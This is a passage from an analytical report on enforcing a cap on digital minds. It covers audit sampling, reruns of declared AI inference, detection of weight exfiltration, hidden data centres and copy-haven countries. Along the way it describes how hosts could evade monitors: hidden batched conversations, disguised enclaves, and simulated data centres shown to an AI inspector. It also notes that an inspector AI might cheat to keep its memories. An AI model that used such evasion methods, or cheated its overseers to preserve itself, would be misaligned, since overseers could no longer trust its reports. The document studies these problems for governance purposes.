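They point out that the taps stop the results of hidden work from leaving but do not prevent the work itself. That would keep a host from selling an unlicensed mind's work as a contract lawyer, as long as the mind cannot pass that work off as a lawful mind's. It would not stop a host from keeping a mind for private amusement, or an upload from living undisturbed in a simulated house, since neither mind has to send anything out.

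Taps inside the data centre could catch an emulation spread over 1,560 chips, because it has to send data between servers, but they would miss a mind that fits on one server. Baker and colleagues calculate that the traffic through a single internal tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the auditor could keep only a sample. Another option is to restrict the connections themselves, which Scher and Thiergart favour for limiting AI training. In their example, chips are placed in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough capacity outside it to carry text. One of Hanson's uploads would have to span 13 such groups and would probably run extremely slowly.

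Sampling is also how an auditor would check most other records. Suppose that a fraction f of a site's machine time is undeclared, and that each check looks at a random chip at a random moment. One check misses the undeclared work with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to the site with 100,000 accelerators.

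| What the host hides | Share of machine time | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| One of Hanson's uploads | 1.56 per cent | 190 |
| 1,000 one-chip minds | 1 per cent | 300 |
| 100 one-chip minds | 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
| A single one-chip mind | 0.001 per cent | 300,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share that the host hides, not on the size of the site, so 300 checks would also find a 1 per cent violation among a million chips. Finding one small mind is much harder. If the authority spread 300,000 checks over a year, it would make about 34 an hour. Software could easily manage that, but the mind might run for most of the year before a check found it.

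The formula assumes that the auditor recognises undeclared work whenever a check lands on it. If that happens only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many checks. The formula also assumes that the host has no warning. With a minute's warning, a host can pause a small mind and restart it later, so it is safer to check past moments, using records the host has already committed to.

### Running the declared work again

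To check a past moment, an auditor has to establish that the host did the work it declared. The most direct way is to rerun the work, and Baker and colleagues propose doing this for a random sample on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured. The auditor supplies and guards the chips, and the host controls what information leaves the room.

An honest rerun may not give exactly the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and on accelerators the order of the additions can change from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. A language model also chooses its words partly at random. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the host records the seed for its random numbers, and the auditor runs the same model with the same seed and tests whether the remaining differences are small enough to be rounding errors.

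*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test needs no more than 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect almost perfectly that a host has compressed a model's weights to four bits each. Enforcers of a cap need to detect this kind of cheating because a host that declares a model with 16-bit weights but runs a 4-bit version frees three-quarters of the memory the weights would have filled, and can use it for undeclared minds.

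Frequent testing raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test of an honest host has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a hundred independent tests will produce at least one about 63 per cent of the time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a method that an auditor can apply after every response, indefinitely, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The method looks for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers, and in trials on four models it missed some thieves who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to smuggle out a one-terabyte mind file.

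Even if the declared work is genuine, the host may exaggerate how much computing it took and use the difference to run hidden minds. Baker and colleagues describe hosts that claim to have done the same job several times, or that add useless steps to a program and then skip them. The auditor can look for duplicate jobs fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect useless steps to be harder to detect.

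Rerunning a digital mind's work, unlike rerunning a weather forecast, raises a moral problem because the rerun is another running instance. An auditor who replays an hour in which a host mistreated a mind would put a second mind through the same hour. Rerunning 1 per cent of all the minds' activity would also add 1 per cent to the running that the cap is meant to limit. The authority should therefore rerun only ordinary work wherever it can, and verify lawful minds through attestation and the ledger of leases.

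A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the rerun. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing else about it. But Rinberg and colleagues report that, for a model the size of Llama 2, producing such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take at least eight hours.

### When many minds share one set of weights

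The accounts are least reliable when many minds run on the same model. A server usually handles conversations in batches. It reads the model's weights from memory and uses them to produce the next token for every conversation in the batch, so adding a conversation requires few resources beyond the memory for its history.

Suppose that a model's weights take up 440 of the 640 gigabytes on an eight-chip server, and that each conversation needs another 2. The server has room for a hundred:

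(640 − 440) ÷ 2 = 100

A host that declares 50 conversations on a server can run another 50 without adding a chip. Even an auditor who measured the server's memory to within 1 per cent, or 6.4 gigabytes, could miss three conversations. If each conversation counts as one mind, the auditor could miss 37,500 minds across a site with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. The same margin of error would hide 1,000 if each mind needed its own chip.

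Exact reruns might expose some conversations that a host leaves out of its records. In mixture-of-experts models, the software sends each conversation to whichever specialised part of the model is free, so the other conversations in the batch can affect the answer. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning whole batches. They think exact reruns are feasible if the host also fixes its random seeds and does its arithmetic in whole numbers. If the host left an illegal conversation out of its records, the auditor's rerun would lack it too, and some of the lawful answers might come out differently. To avoid this, a careful cheat would put the illegal conversations in separate batches, but that takes more computing time and so makes them easier to find in the accounts.

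The law also has to say when a conversation stops running. Imagine a million virtual friends who each answer messages for a total of one minute a day. If they spread their answers evenly, only about 700 are computing at any given moment:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 700

The host is running either 700 minds or a million, depending on how the law treats the pauses between messages. Counting only executions in progress gives 700, which would let the host keep a million minds while staying under a cap of a few thousand.

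Some minds may be impossible to find by counting conversations. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an advanced AI could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and mistreat them. The ledger would list one lawful instance, and the chips would be doing what the host had declared. An auditor would have to examine the contents of the AI's mind to count the others.

### Encryption hides minds from auditors too

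Encryption that protects a mind from its host also stops auditors from inspecting it. A network tap on an encrypted link records only data that the auditor can't read. Bostrom and Shulman expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide in a digital society, though other kinds of surveillance may become more practical.

For AI models, Baker and colleagues suggest that the host either disclose its keys to chips under its own supervision or do without this kind of encryption in regular operation. Neither suits a digital mind, because the host is the party most likely to copy or mistreat it. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host store the keys to encrypted traffic and hand them over for checking after the connection ends. This works for messages, which lose much of their sensitivity over time, but a key that decrypts a mind's memory would be just as dangerous a year later.

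Attestation partly solves this problem by letting the auditor match each encrypted region of memory, or enclave, to a lease without seeing the mind inside. The auditor can then treat any enclave without a lease as suspicious. But banks and hospitals also use enclaves for data they are not allowed to show to outsiders. If the authority exempts these enclaves, a host can disguise a mind as medical records. Otherwise, the authority needs a way to check them for minds without seeing the private data.

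### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether it found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. To enforce a cap, it might read every process on a server, compare the minds it found with the ledger, and report only "compliant" or "violation".

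**The host** has to trust that nothing but the inspector's verdict gets out. The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe could provide much of this assurance, because the host controls the only way out of the room and can see that a single word leaves it. With one inspection a day, a corrupt inspector could leak at most 365 bits a year through its verdicts, while Hanson's upload takes up 10^15 bits. But even one bit can matter a great deal if it reveals whether a particular dissident is running on a particular server.

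The authority has to trust that the host is showing the inspector the real machines. A host might instead present a simulated data centre in which everything is in order. Attestation can confirm that the inspector's code is unaltered, but the authority would also need cameras and sealed cables to confirm what the inspector is connected to. Publishing the inspector's code would also let a host run its own copy and test disguises until one passed. Both sides may also overestimate how much they can learn from the published code. If the inspector is a trained AI model, its code and weights can be public without anybody fully understanding how it will behave.

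The inspector can read the thoughts of the minds it inspects, so they have to trust it to ignore everything except the violations that the law specifies, though they may have had no say in the arrangement. A government that could change the inspector's instructions would have a powerful means of abuse.

The inspector would also be a running instance. If it spent an hour on each server and checked all 12,500 daily, about 520 copies would have to run around the clock, and the cap would have to allow for them. At a thousand times human speed, each copy would lose about 1,000 hours of experience whenever it discarded its memories of an inspection. An inspector that minded this loss would have a reason to cheat, so the authority would need one that accepts it willingly.

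An inspector that forgets what it saw would also cause trouble in court. A host accused of running 40 illegal minds would want to see the evidence, but the inspector would be the only witness and would remember nothing. The inspector could make an encrypted record whenever it found a violation and leave it on the site for a judge to open. The host's privacy would then depend on the inspector's accuracy, because every false alarm would leave a detailed record of lawful private activity.

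Scher and Thiergart consider a simpler version, in which an AI system that both sides trust evaluates a model and reveals only the result. They think it would be very useful but say it depends on favourable developments in AI.

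## Finding hidden and offline computers

An audit covers only the computers that the authority knows about. A host could pass every inspection at its registered data centre while running a thousand unlicensed minds in a warehouse elsewhere. Inspectors can check a declared site by visiting it and comparing what is there with what the host declared, but showing that a country has no undeclared sites would require the authority to rule out every other building in it.

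### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what countries declared. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promised not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check the materials and buildings it declared. It also began a secret weapons programme that went undetected for a decade. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the agency's Iraq office, recounts that most of the secret work at the Tuwaitha research centre went on in undeclared buildings. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha but had no authority to look in those buildings.

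According to the IAEA's account of its first inspections after the Gulf War, the press had speculated about secret work in Iraq for years, but nobody had given the agency hard information. The agency's first leads came from national governments. Although the UN Security Council now let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq and question anyone, it still took them months to get an admission. Iraq denied doing any weapons work until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Baute credits the breakthrough to unannounced visits, swabs that picked up particles of nuclear material, and patient study of what Iraq had bought abroad. Iraq handed over many more documents in 1995, after the general who had supervised the programme left the country and seemed likely to talk.

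In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Additional Protocol, under which countries give inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared nuclear work. Even with this access, the agency is slow to conclude that there is none. Nearly thirty years later, it has done so for little more than half of the countries that have accepted the protocol. IAEA figures for 2024 show that 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and the protocol in force. The agency was satisfied that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 others it could vouch only for the declared material. For the following year, the EU (2026) reported 75 again, with 63 still under evaluation.

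Sometimes inspectors can't resolve their suspicions about a site until the government changes. Chehayeb and Alsayed (2026), in *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards*, report that inspectors began digging in August at a site in eastern Syria that they link to the former government's secret programme. Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in the same province in 2007.

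With enough access, inspectors can also correctly conclude that something is absent. By 7 March 2003, the agency had made 247 inspections at 147 sites in Iraq and had found no sign that the weapons programme had restarted, although it asked for more time to be sure. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion found nothing to contradict this. Baute contrasts these inspections with the previous four years, when Iraq admitted no inspectors and the agency relied on satellite photographs, trade records and defectors' stories. The photographs were useful for planning visits but could not establish whether nuclear work was going on. Baute had an obvious interest in saying that inspections have no substitute, but what happened in Iraq supports him.

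An authority would have more trouble finding traces of past minds than of past work with uranium, which leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later. A wiped computer may hold no trace of the minds it ran. Minds that are still running would be easier to detect than plutonium, which can sit unnoticed in a vault, because they use electricity and give off heat.

### Why the search is the weakest part

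*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how to enforce a treaty that restricts powerful AI by controlling chips. It starts from the principle that any collection of chips large enough for someone to break the rules with must be supervised. It divides enforcement into three problems: stopping anyone from using supervised chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go only to supervised sites, and finding the existing chips that nobody supervises.

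They sorted the measures in eight proposed schemes under these headings and found that the proposals concentrate on chips already under supervision. They then considered what happens as a violation requires fewer chips. The search for hidden chips fails first, because a smaller site is harder to tell from an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings of that size. Supervision should still work, because inspectors monitor each chip separately and can cut the power to the whole site as a last resort. Control of new chips should also hold up for some years, because so few companies can make them and governments could halt production if necessary.

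Cutting the power to a site is a poor last resort for enforcing a cap on minds. It could destroy whatever the minds there had experienced since their last backup, and a hidden host may not keep backups.

If a registry captured every new chip, the authority would have to search only for chips sold before the registry began. A hidden site could not buy replacements when its chips failed, so hidden capacity would gradually shrink. Smuggling would slow or reverse that decline.

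The stock of older chips is already large. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a catalogue of the world's largest AI data centres. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden site. If each of those chips were equal to an H100, together they could hold a million minds that need one chip each, or about 640 of Hanson's uploads:

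1,000,000 ÷ 1,560 ≈ 641

An authority may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and, according to its *Methodology*, relies mainly on satellite images, building permits and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. An authority with legal powers could ask the known owners, most of which are large companies, where their chips are, but it would still have to find the unknown owners.

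### What a site looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and cooling equipment is usually the most visible sign of a data centre. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one H100) draws about 100 megawatts. Sites this large or larger also need heavy power lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, considers it unlikely that any large data centre now gets its power through buried lines.

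A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, a little more than a quarter of a football pitch. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that it would normally have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers next to such a small building stands out.

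A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the long metal boxes found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites provide little evidence of exactly where detection fails, but the change in cooling equipment is a good reason to expect it to fail somewhere near 10 megawatts.

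Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. A data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, cold stores and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site that small is also hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial customers, of which the United States alone has millions. The records belong to power companies, so a foreign inspector needs the government's cooperation to see them.

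Other instruments help mostly at close range. Aerial photographs can show details a few centimetres across, but only on the outside of a building, and the aircraft needs permission to fly over. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or radio emissions have to be near the suspected site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

People may notice what instruments miss, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a weaker supplement to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. But a small site has few employees who could talk, and Baute found defectors hard to use because anyone can embellish or invent a story that nobody can check.

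The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with the number of minds each site could hold. The last column assumes a hundred virtual friends on every eight-chip server, as in the earlier example.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Prospects of finding it | Minds at one chip each | Hanson's uploads | Virtual friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Good; difficult to conceal | 100,000 | 64 | 1,250,000 |
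| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly good, unless the owner conceals it | 10,000 | 6 | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much poorer | 1,000 | 0 | 12,500 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | 100 | 0 | 1,200 |

Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it. Whether such a site would undermine a cap depends on how many chips each mind needs. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could add six emulations to a country's population, which would hardly matter, or 10,000 artificial minds that need one chip each, which might be enough to undermine the cap.

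The emulations are harder to find than their size suggests. One of Hanson's uploads draws at most 1.6 megawatts, half as much as the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. An upload could also run slowly on about 125 ordinary servers. At roughly 800 watts each, these would draw 100 kilowatts, no more than the shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten's study excludes ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, so even its cautious conclusions do not cover this case.

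They also say that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images. With more effort, analysts might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. They did not investigate deliberate concealment in depth, and they did not consider legal objections to the search, how rival governments would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after somebody finds a violation.

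The task is likely to get harder as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After five years, the same computing would need about a tenth of the power:

1.6^5 ≈ 10.5

A new site equal to 10,000 H100s would then draw about 1 megawatt and look like a supermarket. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for data centres. They think a government that already had the chips could probably hide a group of 5,000, which would draw only 6 megawatts. Those chips could run three of Hanson's uploads or 5,000 one-chip minds.

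### What an empty search proves

Suppose that intelligence reports lead the authority to put the chance that a country has a hidden site at 20 per cent. It carries out a search that finds 60 per cent of such sites, and finds nothing. To see how much this should reassure anyone, imagine a hundred countries under the same suspicion. Twenty of them have a site. The search finds twelve of these and misses eight, so it comes up empty in 88 countries, of which eight are guilty:

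8 ÷ 88 ≈ 9 per cent

The search has roughly halved the probability that there are hidden sites. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the search would have to find about 96 per cent of such sites.

A second search that finds 60 per cent would lower the 9 per cent to about 4, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Another look at the same satellite images would probably miss the same buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining methods that rely on different signs, such as images and electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill. If the suspected site is too small for either method to find, the authority learns nothing from the empty searches and should keep its estimate at 20 per cent.

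False alarms are the opposite problem. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent buildings and the authority applies it to 30,000 of them, it will get 300 false alarms:

30,000 × 0.01 = 300

If ten more buildings do hold hidden computers and the test catches six of them, the authority has 306 addresses to visit, of which about 2 per cent hold hidden computers. The nuclear inspectors in Iraq, who had exceptional powers and the world's attention, visited 147 sites in a little over three months. At that pace, visiting 306 addresses would take more than six months.

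A second, unrelated test with the same accuracy would cut the 300 false alarms to about three. It would also drop two or three of the six real sites, leaving the authority with a manageable list that contains fewer than half of the hidden computers. The figure of 30,000 is an upper estimate that covers only data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If the authority had to screen a million ordinary commercial buildings, the first test alone would produce 10,000 false alarms.

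### Minds that are offline or slow

A licensed runtime stops when it cannot renew its lease, so a mind that runs for long without a network connection is probably running on altered software, from a file that somebody has already decrypted. The ledger does not list it, and its chips do not respond to location checks. It also has no messages to intercept, no customers who might report it and no income to trace. The authority can find it only through the hardware purchase, the electricity it uses, the heat it gives off and the few people who know about it.

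A host can weaken two of these signs, the electricity and the heat, by running the mind slowly, although chips draw some power even when idle. The host still has to buy just as much memory.

For a host that wants to make money, these are expensive precautions. An offline contract lawyer cannot consult new cases or talk to clients, and somebody has to carry the work in and out. If the lawyer also runs at a hundredth of human speed, it gets through less than four days of work in a year:

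365 ÷ 100 = 3.65

A slow, offline mind occupies hardware that could have run a full-speed worker. Most commercial offenders will probably prefer fast, connected minds, and will then have to deal with customers, payments and competitors who obey the law.

A cruel host gives up much less by isolating its computer. It needs no customers, and isolation may suit it because the victim cannot call for help. Running the victim slowly would reduce how much it suffers in a year, but nothing compels the host to do so. Running an artificial mind that fits on one H100 draws about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater, so a survey of buildings could not single it out. Tormenting an emulation would take far more equipment, and that is currently the best protection emulations have.

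Other people might keep a mind offline for harmless reasons. A family might run a copy of a dead relative, or an upload might want to live in private. Each would be one instance over the cap. But an offline mind does not vote, draw a stipend or compete for a job, so it causes almost none of the problems that led Shulman and Bostrom to propose limits on copying. The exception is their concern about minds whose lives are not worth living. A society can tolerate a few thousand undetected offline minds if its cap is meant to protect wages and elections, but perhaps not even one if the cap is meant to prevent torture.

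### China's ban on bitcoin mining

No country has searched for hidden digital minds, but China has tried to suppress bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the winners earn new coins. The machines run day and night and use a great deal of electricity. China was the centre of the industry until its government banned mining in 2021 and began a crackdown that June.

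The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimates each country's share of the network's hashrate, the total number of guesses per second. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that China's share was falling sharply even before the crackdown. The centre's later figures, reported in CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022), put it at 34.3 per cent in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3 per cent in September. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the return to a sudden rise in covert mining. In January 2022, the last month in the centre's data, China had 21.11 per cent, second only to the United States with 37.84 per cent, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

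The reported zero is hard to believe, and CoinDesk questioned whether an industry could vanish for two months and then regain a fifth of the world's mining in a single month. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, the centre combines location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings, and only some pools take part. The centre does not observe the machines itself. The newspaper adds that the data suggest miners disguised their locations until they thought it was safe to stop.

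The American figures fit that explanation. Rauchs puts the American share of mining at 35.4 per cent at the end of August, up from 16.8 per cent in April, and also reports large gains for Kazakhstan and Russia. In September, when China reappeared in the data, the American share fell to 27.7 per cent. Some of the mining credited to the United States that summer may have been in China all along. If so, the ban drove many miners abroad but never came close to stopping the rest.

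The miners used an enormous amount of electricity by the standards of a hidden data centre. Most estimates put the whole network's draw at more than 10 gigawatts at the time, so the miners' fifth was at least 2 gigawatts. That is enough for two million H100s, which could hold two million one-chip minds or nearly 1,300 of Hanson's uploads. The miners presumably spread this load over many sites.

Bitcoin mining was still going on in China four years after the 2021 ban. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, cites the tracking service Hashrate Index, which ranked China third at the end of October 2025, with 14 per cent of the network's computing power. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025) gives another firm's estimate of 15 to 20 per cent. The whole network had become several times faster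 since 2021, so even 14 per cent was more computing power than China's miners had used just before the ban.

The Chinese state may have been able to find the mines. Reuters reported that miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre building in provinces with surplus energy. Blockhead quotes a company executive who thinks regional economic incentives had made the policy more flexible. Local officials may have known about many mines but tolerated them for the income. Officials would be similarly tempted to overlook violations of a cap on digital minds in any town that depends on its data centres for jobs and taxes.

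In other ways, miners are easier to catch than hosts of hidden minds. A miner has to send its results to the network to get paid, and anyone can work out the network's total hashrate from public records. Outsiders therefore knew that computing on this scale was happening, even when they were unsure which country it was in. There is no public total for minds, so a hidden population of the same size might not show up in any statistics.

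The ban also lacked a registry of machine buyers, which a cap could include. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to company filings that Blockhead cites, even though China had banned the machines' main use. A source told Reuters that the share passed half in the second quarter of 2025. A registry like the one proposed for accelerators would have given the authorities the buyers' names, and they could have asked where the machines were.

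## Countries that refuse to enforce the cap

When China banned bitcoin mining, many miners moved to other countries. Hosts of digital minds could do the same if some country became a copy haven, a country that lets them run instances the cap forbids elsewhere. A host there can operate openly, and foreign inspectors cannot enter its data centre unless the government lets them.

### What a haven would gain

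The tighter the cap, the more a haven stands to earn. By limiting copying, a cap keeps the pay for digital work high in the capped countries, and hosts in a haven can charge less. Suppose that a digital lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $50,000 under the cap. If the haven's hosts run 100,000 extra copies that earn $40,000 each, and the government takes a third of the profit, it collects $1 billion a year:

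100,000 × (40,000 − 10,000) ÷ 3 = 1,000,000,000

That would be a large sum for a small country with spare electricity.

A haven can also allow working conditions that other countries forbid. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson predicts that most digital workers will be copies that work for eight hours and then end. A copy that also rests for sixteen hours needs three times as much hardware for each hour of work, so a country that outlawed such short lives would raise its hosts' costs. Hanson thinks minimum wages would also put a country at a disadvantage and tempt businesses to evade the law with hidden copies.

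Some governments might refuse to enforce the cap on principle. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many moral views consider it important to create good new lives. On those views, failing to fill the future with flourishing digital minds would be a catastrophe. A government that agreed might see itself as offering asylum to minds that other countries refuse to run.

The minds would not have to leave the haven to sell their work. Hanson expects most of them to have desk jobs, and the product of a desk job can travel over a network. Very little capacity is needed for this. A lawyer typing 40 words a minute produces about four bytes a second, so a link of 128 kilobits a second, which is roughly what a good home connection offered in 2000, could carry the typing of 4,000 lawyers:

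128,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 4 = 4,000

Distance matters more to fast minds than to humans. A signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Human clients would hardly notice the delay, but to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, it would feel like 100 seconds. Fast minds in a distant haven would therefore be better suited to delivering finished documents than to working closely with fast minds elsewhere.

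### How quickly a haven could catch up

Hanson told io9 that if most places are slow and cautious about the first emulations, the new economy will thrive in the few that are not, and these will "soon dominate the world". He also thinks such an economy could double every month.

At that rate, a haven that starts with 1 per cent of the capped world's digital population draws level in less than seven months. After *n* doublings, its share is 0.01 × 2^n, which reaches 1 when

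n = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

After a year, it would have 41 times as many minds as the capped world. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows.

| The haven's population doubles every | Time to catch up from 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| month | 6.6 months |
| six months | 3.3 years |
| year | 6.6 years |
| two years | 13 years |

Doubling every month would take a very large supply of chips and power. If the capped world runs 10 million minds on one chip each, the haven starts with 100,000 chips and needs 12.8 million after seven months. It would have to install 6.4 million of these in the seventh month alone, whereas Nvidia sells millions of accelerators in a year. The new chips would also need 6.4 gigawatts of additional power that month, about the output of six large nuclear reactors.

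In a 1994 essay, Hanson argued that uploads can multiply only as fast as factories can make their brains and bodies and somebody can pay for them. Monthly doubling might be possible once digital workers run the factories and build new ones. A country that became a haven would start without such factories and have to buy its chips from the few foreign companies that make them.

A country that refuses to enforce the cap could add digital minds much faster than it could add chips, by running many of them on each server. But these minds would share the same processors, so the country's population would grow far more than its output, and it would need output to dominate the world economy.

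The haven's minds also need customers. Hanson allows for this too, writing in the essay that a labour market takes time to absorb new workers. If foreigners will not buy the minds' services, the minds can sell only to one another, and those sales do not bring in the foreign currency needed to import chips.

These limits make domination within a year very unlikely, but they do not refute Hanson's argument. A haven that doubled its population every year would still catch up in under seven years if the capped world did not grow. Countries that wanted to keep the cap would have to hold back the haven's growth for decades.

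### A data haven in the North Sea

Some entrepreneurs have already tried to sell computing beyond the reach of other countries' laws. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo's founders planned to host material that was illegal elsewhere, such as online casinos and company records that no court could demand. They predicted revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

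HavenCo attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. It was cut off for two months when the company providing its cable connection went bankrupt, and its satellite link carried only 128 kilobits a second. That would have been enough to carry the text typed by thousands of digital lawyers, but not enough for a busy hosting company. One founder, Ryan Lackey, estimated that hosting a computer there cost ten times as much as on land.

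Even with a better connection, HavenCo would have had trouble finding customers. A company that kept its records on Sealand was still subject to the courts wherever it did business, and a judge could order it to produce them. Gambling companies that wanted to take payments in a country had to incorporate there, and once they had, they usually rented computers there too. Criminals could use stolen credit cards to rent servers anywhere.

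HavenCo also fell out with Sealand's ruling family, which wanted other countries' respect and turned down a film-streaming business for fear that the United States would put pressure on Britain. According to Lackey, the family then took over the company and broke its agreement with him, though Bates's son disputes his account. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008. Grimmelmann concludes that the company failed because Sealand had too little law, with no institutions that could protect HavenCo from Sealand's rulers.

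A copy haven, a country that refuses to enforce the cap, has power stations, banks and courts that hosts can use. A host there can sell a digital lawyer's work abroad without storing anything that is illegal in the client's country. But investors would still worry that the government might seize their data centres. The minds would have more to fear, because a country that attracts hosts by promising not to regulate them may not protect the minds.

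### Ships and the ports that inspect them

Shipping shows that permissive countries can attract a great deal of business. A ship's owner can register it in almost any country, which then becomes responsible for the ship's safety and working conditions. Owners often choose a "flag of convenience", a foreign registry with low taxes or light rules. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* reports that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the three largest registries at the start of 2026. Together they had about 45 per cent of the world's carrying capacity, or 1.115 billion of 2.5 billion tons. The countries whose owners had the largest fleets were Greece, China and Japan.

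The countries that receive the ships responded by inspecting them in port. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) describes how this works in Europe and Canada, where 27 maritime authorities take part. In 2025, they made 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 from their ports. They also rank flags by how often their ships were detained over the past three years. Cameroon is at the bottom of the black list, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are on the white list, with detention rates between 3 and 6 per cent. A white-listed flag can help a ship qualify as low-risk, so a registry can attract owners by keeping its standards up.

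In a 2006 book on these registries, DeSombre argued that they compete by offering middling standards rather than the lowest ones, and examined how port inspections, labour action and trade restrictions can raise those standards. The safety benefits are harder to measure. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007), which used 183,819 inspections, found a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents but not of less serious ones. Owners also still escape some of their obligations. Vuillemey shows in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* that many put each ship in a separate company, which limits what victims can recover, and switch to another flag for its last voyage to the scrapyard.

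Port inspection works because a ship has to dock to deliver its cargo. It misses ships that only pass along the coast, and the heads of the Paris MoU warn that some substandard ships now do this. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* quotes their earlier warning about "shadow fleets" that never call at the region's ports. A digital mind delivers its work as a message, which doesn't show how many copies are running where it was sent from, so the closest equivalent to docking is the customer's payment.

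### Where the money went when banks began to share information

Bank secrecy is a closer precedent, because money, like a digital mind, can cross borders over a network. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that every haven agreed within five days, and that havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

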